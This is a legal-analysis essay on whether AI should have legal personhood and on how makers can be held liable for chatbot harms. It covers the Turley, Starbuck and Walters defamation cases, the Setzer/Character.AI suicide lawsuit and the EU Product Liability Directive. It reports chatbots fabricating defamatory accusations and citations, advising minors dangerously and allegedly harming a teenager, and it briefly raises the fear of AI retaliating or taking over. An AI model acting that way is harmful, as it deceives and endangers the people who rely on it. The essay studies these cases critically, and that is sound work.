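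The line has also failed in practice. In 1927 the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled feeble-minded, although nobody doubted that she was human. The officials needed no theory of robot rights to do what Stevens fears.

Extending rights to machines does not logically take any away from people. A legislature could provide that every human being has rights and that anything else able to suffer has some too. Ehrett's prediction about public attitudes could still come true, but he cites no case in which protecting animals or companies made disabled people less safe.

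### Companies, idols and trustees

The main gap in Stevens's argument is the step from natural rights to legal ones. He asks whether robots would qualify for natural rights, "which in practice means rights protected by police forces and courts", and answers that they would not. But police forces and courts also protect companies' property. A company is not human, does not bear God's image, and has no interest in life or liberty apart from the people involved in it. If these facts do not prevent a company from being a legal person, they cannot by themselves prevent an AI from being one.

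Stevens's best reply would be Solum's observation that a company may be only "a placeholder for the rights of natural persons". If the government seizes a company's warehouse, it takes something from the shareholders. On this view, a company's legal rights stand in for the natural rights of humans, while an AI's would not. That is a good reason not to infer from the existence of companies that an AI deserves constitutional rights. It does not rule out legal personhood for an AI that served human purposes, because that arrangement would also represent human interests. Solum also mentions stranger legal persons, including ships that courts could find "guilty" and a family idol in India for which an appeal court appointed a lawyer in a custody dispute.

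Ehrett is more consistent than Stevens about companies. He thinks their broad modern rights depart from the founders' view that a business had only the powers in its charter, and he wants free-speech law to favour human beings over "legal abstractions". Anyone who believes that legal rights come only from natural rights should probably agree with him. Otherwise companies remain an exception, and defenders of AI personhood can ask for a similar exception for AI.

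Solum's other thought experiment gives a possible example of such an exception. A program begins by helping a human trustee run simple trusts. It becomes so good at investing that people who set up trusts order the trustee to follow its advice, and eventually one of them does without the human trustee. Solum suggested that the program might buy insurance to compensate beneficiaries for its mistakes, perhaps more cheaply than a person could. Nobody could jail the program for theft, but there would be no need to deter it if it were unable to steal.

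Solum found the program's judgement more troubling. A trustee instructed to buy Imperial Russian bonds has to notice when a revolution makes them worthless. A trustee must also treat beneficiaries fairly and know when to settle a lawsuit. No program in 1992 could do all this, though current AI systems can at least follow the news. Throughout, Solum asks about competence, cost and accountability, without needing to ask whether God made the program or whether it has a life of its own to protect.

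Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, goes beyond the idea of an AI trustee. In a 2024 essay in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, which Ehrett quotes at length, she observes that American law has never had a single definition of a person, and asks whether a sentient AI might have rights to free speech, to association and against unreasonable searches. She imagines an AI that convinces a court that it can think and is unhappy, and asks whether the court should then tell it that it is "effectively chattel". Her history is a fair answer to the view that the legal category is fixed. But an AI could convince a court that it is unhappy without being so, and Stevens's doubts about human impressions apply fully here.

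Forrest also warns that if AI becomes more powerful than people, it may treat people as they treated it. Ehrett replies that this is a reason to stop building such systems, not to give them rights. Solum had responded similarly to the opposite fear, that AIs with rights might take over.

Ehrett raises a practical difficulty that Stevens's essay does not. A human being or a company has boundaries, but a chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many data centres. If a conversation causes harm, it is unclear whether the legal person would be the model or the interface. Lawmakers might solve this with a register, as they do for companies, but they would first have to decide what to register.

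Stevens also supports the aims of Ohio's House Bill 469, which would forbid AI systems to own property or serve as company directors. These bans would close off the practical route to personhood that an argument from human nature leaves open. But he notes that legislators have never felt the need to declare that hammers are not persons, and he worries that by denying that AI is conscious, the bill suggests that it might be.

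Pope Leo XIV made both a moral and a practical case in his address to AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He called machines tools, not persons (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, in Italian). Quoting his own encyclical, he said that they have no body, do not live through joy and pain, and do not know love or responsibility from the inside. This argument is close to Stevens's claim about interests, and the Pope made it in that passage without mentioning the image of God.

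His practical objection, as quoted in English in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, was that rights or legal personhood for AI risk "obscuring human responsibility and leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity". A large company usually has assets and directors, even if it seems faceless to people who sue it. Critics of the 2017 proposal had already pointed out that an electronic person would have neither unless people supplied them. Unlike the natural-rights argument, this objection applies directly to proposals to make an AI a legal person for convenience.

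## 2023 to 2026: making AI companies pay for harm

In May 2023, Stevens set out his plan for making AI companies pay for harm in Mind Matters' *Let's Apply Existing Laws to Regulate AI*. Robert J. Marks had already collected examples of chatbots giving dangerous advice. Snapchat's chatbot had told a user posing as a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis at a party, and Amazon's Alexa had given a ten-year-old a "challenge" involving a coin and a live plug. Marks wanted a simple law making companies responsible for what their AI does. Stevens thought courts could use two existing doctrines.

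### Defective products and dangerous activities

Both doctrines are forms of strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of intent, recklessness or carelessness. Under strict products liability, a customer whose ladder collapses has to prove that a defect in its design or manufacture caused her injury, or that the maker failed to warn her of a risk. Stevens would apply this to chatbots by making the company liable whenever a user reasonably relies on a bot's advice and damage follows. His version is broader than strict products liability because it does not require a defect. If a medical chatbot gave the best advice available and a patient who followed it still got worse, the company could be liable.

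The other doctrine, liability for abnormally dangerous activities, dates from the 19th century. Stevens's example is a toxic waste plant next to a residential area. He gives three factors:

- the activity is not a common one;
- it poses a serious, foreseeable danger of physical injury to outsiders who gain nothing from it;
- it can cause such harm even if everyone involved acts reasonably.

Stevens thinks AI could satisfy all three. He is probably right that careful programmers can still produce a harmful system. But he calls AI uncommon because only a few companies provide it, and by that reasoning electricity would be uncommon too. The factor about physical harm to outsiders does not fit his examples. A child who takes a chatbot's advice is one of its users, and a professor whom it defames has no physical injury. The doctrine would be much better suited to an AI system that runs a chemical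 plant. Henderson (2026) makes a similar point in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, contrasting an AI-enabled treadmill with an AI demolition robot, which poses a quite different risk.

Stevens would hold AI makers liable because they know more about their products than users do and can test them, warn people about them and insure against injuries. He makes an exception when criminals misuse AI. The criminals would then answer for their own crimes, unless the programmers had built the system to facilitate them. This exception may be too generous to companies. If a company sells a voice-cloning tool and ignores obvious signs that fraudsters are using it, the fraud is foreseeable even though the company did not build the tool for fraud.

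Stevens expected victims to enforce these rules mainly through civil lawsuits. Because these are slow and expensive, he suggested special fast-track courts for harm caused by AI. Prosecutors could act faster, and victims would not need to pay lawyers, but he found the idea of police rounding up programmers over chatbot messages "a tad authoritarian". He mentioned reports that Chinese authorities had arrested a man for using ChatGPT to write a false story about a fatal train accident, though that case involved a user rather than a programmer.

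### Jonathan Turley and the law of libel

In 2023, Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, discovered that ChatGPT had falsely reported that someone had accused him of sexual harassment. The trip on which the harassment supposedly occurred never happened, and the newspaper article ChatGPT cited did not exist.

In *Can Professor Turley Sue ChatGPT for Libel?* (Mind Matters, 2023), Stevens explained why Turley would still have trouble winning. He would have to prove that the defendant published a false and defamatory statement about him and that it caused him actual injury. As a public figure, he would also have to show, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. That is a higher standard of proof than the usual "more likely than not". Stevens thought that a text-generating program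 could not know or care whether a sentence was true, and that its creators knew it would produce humanlike text but could not foresee any particular sentence.

Marks made the point more broadly in *Exploring the Mind-Brain Relationship and Challenging Materialism*, a Mind Matters podcast transcript largely about AI and law. He argued that AI cannot be responsible for what it writes because it does not understand what it writes, so the fault lies with the programmers. His argument explains why blaming a chatbot is odd, but companies, again, can be defendants without understanding what they do.

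Stevens asked how Turley could prove that the programmers knew the statement was false. He suggested that it might be easier to prove recklessness, meaning that they had released software that would produce defamatory lies and did not care. Even then, he thought libel law would work badly, because injured people have to bring their own cases and there might be millions of victims. He doubted that a class action would help, because each person defamed by a chatbot has to prove a different lie and a different injury, unlike people hurt by the same faulty toothbrush, who have much the same claim. He preferred a specialised court, like those for traffic tickets, though claimants there would still have to prove what the chatbot had told somebody else.

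When Marks complained that some people blame the AI instead of its makers, Stevens proposed a "follow the money" test, which is to check whether somebody is getting paid because of the bad advice. The test usually identifies a defendant who can afford to pay. But a company also earns money from customers who misuse a good product, so earning money is not enough to show that the company should pay. The test also identifies nobody when volunteers give their software away.

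Stevens took seriously an objection from Tom Gilson, an editor at The Stream, that people disagree about what counts as harm when a chatbot only produces words. He suggested a carefully drafted statute, modelled on fraud law, against AI advice that injures people who rely on it. That would be a new law, so he was already less confident in existing doctrines than the title of his May article suggests.

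### The Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with fictional characters, and had become attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

In *How To Sue A Chatbot For Causing Suicide*, published by Mind Matters in November 2024, Stevens welcomed the lawsuit because Garcia's lawyers had applied existing law to an unprecedented situation. He listed two strict-liability claims, for defective design and failure to warn, and a claim for ordinary negligence. Another negligence claim relied on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. Garcia also sued for unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.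 Stevens wrote that she had filed the complaint in Georgia, but the heading of *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) shows that she filed it in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, in Orlando.

The defendants in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. For her May 2025 order, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether they could support a claim. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, so product defect law did not apply. Conway observed that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a plaintiff alleged that its design had distracted a driver. Conway decided that Garcia could sue over defects in the app, but not over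 the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the app's failure to check users' ages and its characters' humanlike mannerisms.

Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Such a holding would have raised the question of constitutional protection. She dismissed the emotional distress claim, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother was not present, but let the remaining claims go ahead.

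The ruling supports Stevens's view that existing law can apply to chatbot makers, and Garcia could sue them without the chatbot being a legal person. But it is narrower than his proposal to make companies pay for harmful advice, because advice consists of ideas and expressions. The boundary between design and expression may also be hard to maintain, because a chatbot's words result from how its makers designed and trained it. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

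No jury considered these questions. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. It was then facing lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, so it is hard to know how much the threat of damages contributed to that decision.

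### Later libel cases

Stevens returned to the subject of libel in November 2025 in *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?*, published by Mind Matters. Robby Starbuck, a social media influencer, had sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its AI falsely described him as a child rapist, among other things, and invented articles to support its claims. Google asked who had typed the questions and why. It argued that Starbuck had no claim over answers he had elicited himself, that reasonable readers would heed its disclaimers, and that he had identified no actual damage.

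Stevens objected that people defamed by AI may never learn where, when or to whom it repeated the lie. This is a good answer to the demand for details that only Google is likely to have. It is a weaker answer to the point about elicited statements, because somebody who provokes a chatbot into defaming him and shows nobody the result has suffered no harm to his reputation. Stevens also repeated the complaint's claim that 2,843,917 users had received the false information. He should have treated that number with more suspicion, because it came from Google's AI and he calls such systems "confirmed lying machines".

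A court has since found that Starbuck would have legal grounds to recover damages if his allegations were true, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. Starbuck reportedly told Google about the falsehoods and got little response. That could help him prove recklessness, since a company that ignores a warning about a specific falsehood can't claim it didn't know.

An earlier defamation lawsuit, *Walters v. OpenAI*, failed. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court found no defamatory statement, no fault on OpenAI's part and no damages, and that Walters had admitted he was not harmed. In the summary of another article, Mind Matters quotes Stevens as favouring a modernised libel law that accounts for the injuries chatbots can cause. He therefore thinks existing law deals adequately with defective products but not with harm to reputation.

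### Harm that nobody foresaw

Stevens wrote in 2023 that only programmers know how their systems work, but this is doubtful for neural networks. Engineers choose the training method and the data, but training sets billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Henderson calls the result a "black box". The makers can still test a model far more thoroughly than a user can, so Stevens's other reasons still hold. The makers' ignorance may even help his case, because a victim will struggle to prove carelessness if nobody can explain why a model failed.

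A more serious problem is that Stevens's standard requires a victim to show that the software caused "foreseeable unreasonable harm", but a month earlier he had written that ChatGPT's creators could not foresee any given utterance. The two statements are compatible if a company only has to foresee the general kind of harm. OpenAI could have predicted that ChatGPT would defame somebody, even though it could not have predicted that the person would be Turley. Conway took a similar approach to negligence, asking whether the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

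The European Parliament raised the idea of electronic persons in 2017 partly because a robot that learns might do something nobody could have predicted. Stevens's standard covers only foreseeable harm, so the maker would owe nothing in such a case and the injured person would bear the loss. Stevens could drop the foreseeability requirement. American law already has no such requirement for manufacturing defects, such as a hidden flaw that makes a bottle explode. But most complaints about AI concern its design, and for design defects, only foreseeable risks count under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law.

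Without foreseeability, recent arguments against blanket strict liability would also apply fully to Stevens's position. Henderson argues that negligence and ordinary product law are flexible enough for most AI, that legislators can write specific rules for potentially catastrophic uses, and that no theory of tort law justifies a separate system for AI. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the maker and its customers. If a company has to pay for every injury but cannot charge for all the good its system does, it may hold back a system that would help more people than it hurts. JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis making a similar objection, which Stevens does not address.

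Ramakrishnan would still make it easier for victims to sue. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would remove much of the difficulty of proving carelessness, which is what draws Stevens to strict liability, but a careful developer could still defend itself.

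Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is a particular problem for a standard based on foreseeability, because a company that never looks for a danger can later claim it was unforeseeable. Courts can rule that the company should have looked, but they would then have to determine what it would have found. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work in advance. Stevens hoped to avoid new bureaucracies of this kind.

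Scholars disagree about insurance too. Stevens treats its availability as a reason to make AI companies pay for harm. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would duplicate cover and raise the total cost of insurance, perhaps by more than the extra safety is worth to the people it protects. Someone who already has health insurance might pay for similar cover again in the price of an AI product. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, is closer to Stevens. He supports liability without fault for some kinds of AI, though not financial or legal AI, with fixed benefits and administrative hearings modelled on workers' compensation. His scheme would do much of what Stevens wants from fast-track courts.

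### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI, without requiring claimants to prove fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the claimant has shown that they are likely.

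The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. European legislators have dealt with much of the problem Parliament was concerned about in 2017 without creating electronic persons. Part of the problem remains, because a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence.

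The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a family like Setzer's might be able to use it. But its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, which would probably lead to the same argument about design and content that Conway faced. The directive does not cover damage to reputation, so it would not help someone in Turley's position.

### Charging the maker or the machine

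A machine's safety can depend on whether the law holds its maker or the machine itself liable for harm. Suppose a warehouse robot has a 30% chance of causing a $2 million injury, and a $300,000 safeguard would reduce the chance to 10%. If the maker is fully liable, the safeguard cuts its expected damages from $600,000 to $200,000. That $400,000 reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so the maker buys it.

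Now suppose the robot is an electronic person, and victims can claim only against its $500,000 fund, which the maker finances. The safeguard cuts the expected payout from $150,000 to $50,000. This saves the maker only $100,000, so it does not buy the safeguard. An injured worker receives at most a quarter of what she is owed.

A defender of electronic personhood can reply that the fund was too small. If the law required the robot to carry $2 million of insurance, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the safeguard would reduce the premium by about $400,000. Lawmakers could instead keep the maker liable for whatever the fund could not pay. Making the robot a person would not prevent this, since employees are persons too and their employers commonly have to pay for their negligence at work. A company could also get the same result without electronic personhood by putting its robots in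 a subsidiary with very little money.

Adequate insurance or continued liability for makers would therefore remove both the main danger of electronic personhood and most of the reason for it. A separate fund could still help if the maker had gone bankrupt, because Stevens's approach might then leave the victim with nobody who could pay damages. Lawmakers can require such a fund without making the robot a person.

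None of these arrangements would do much to prevent harm that nobody foresaw, because nobody would know which safeguard to buy. The law could then only determine who should bear the loss. Stevens's reasons for charging makers also apply here, since the company chose to release the machine and can spread the cost across its customers, while the injured person may have had no choice. But to hold makers liable for unforeseen harm, Stevens would have to drop his requirement that the harm be foreseeable.
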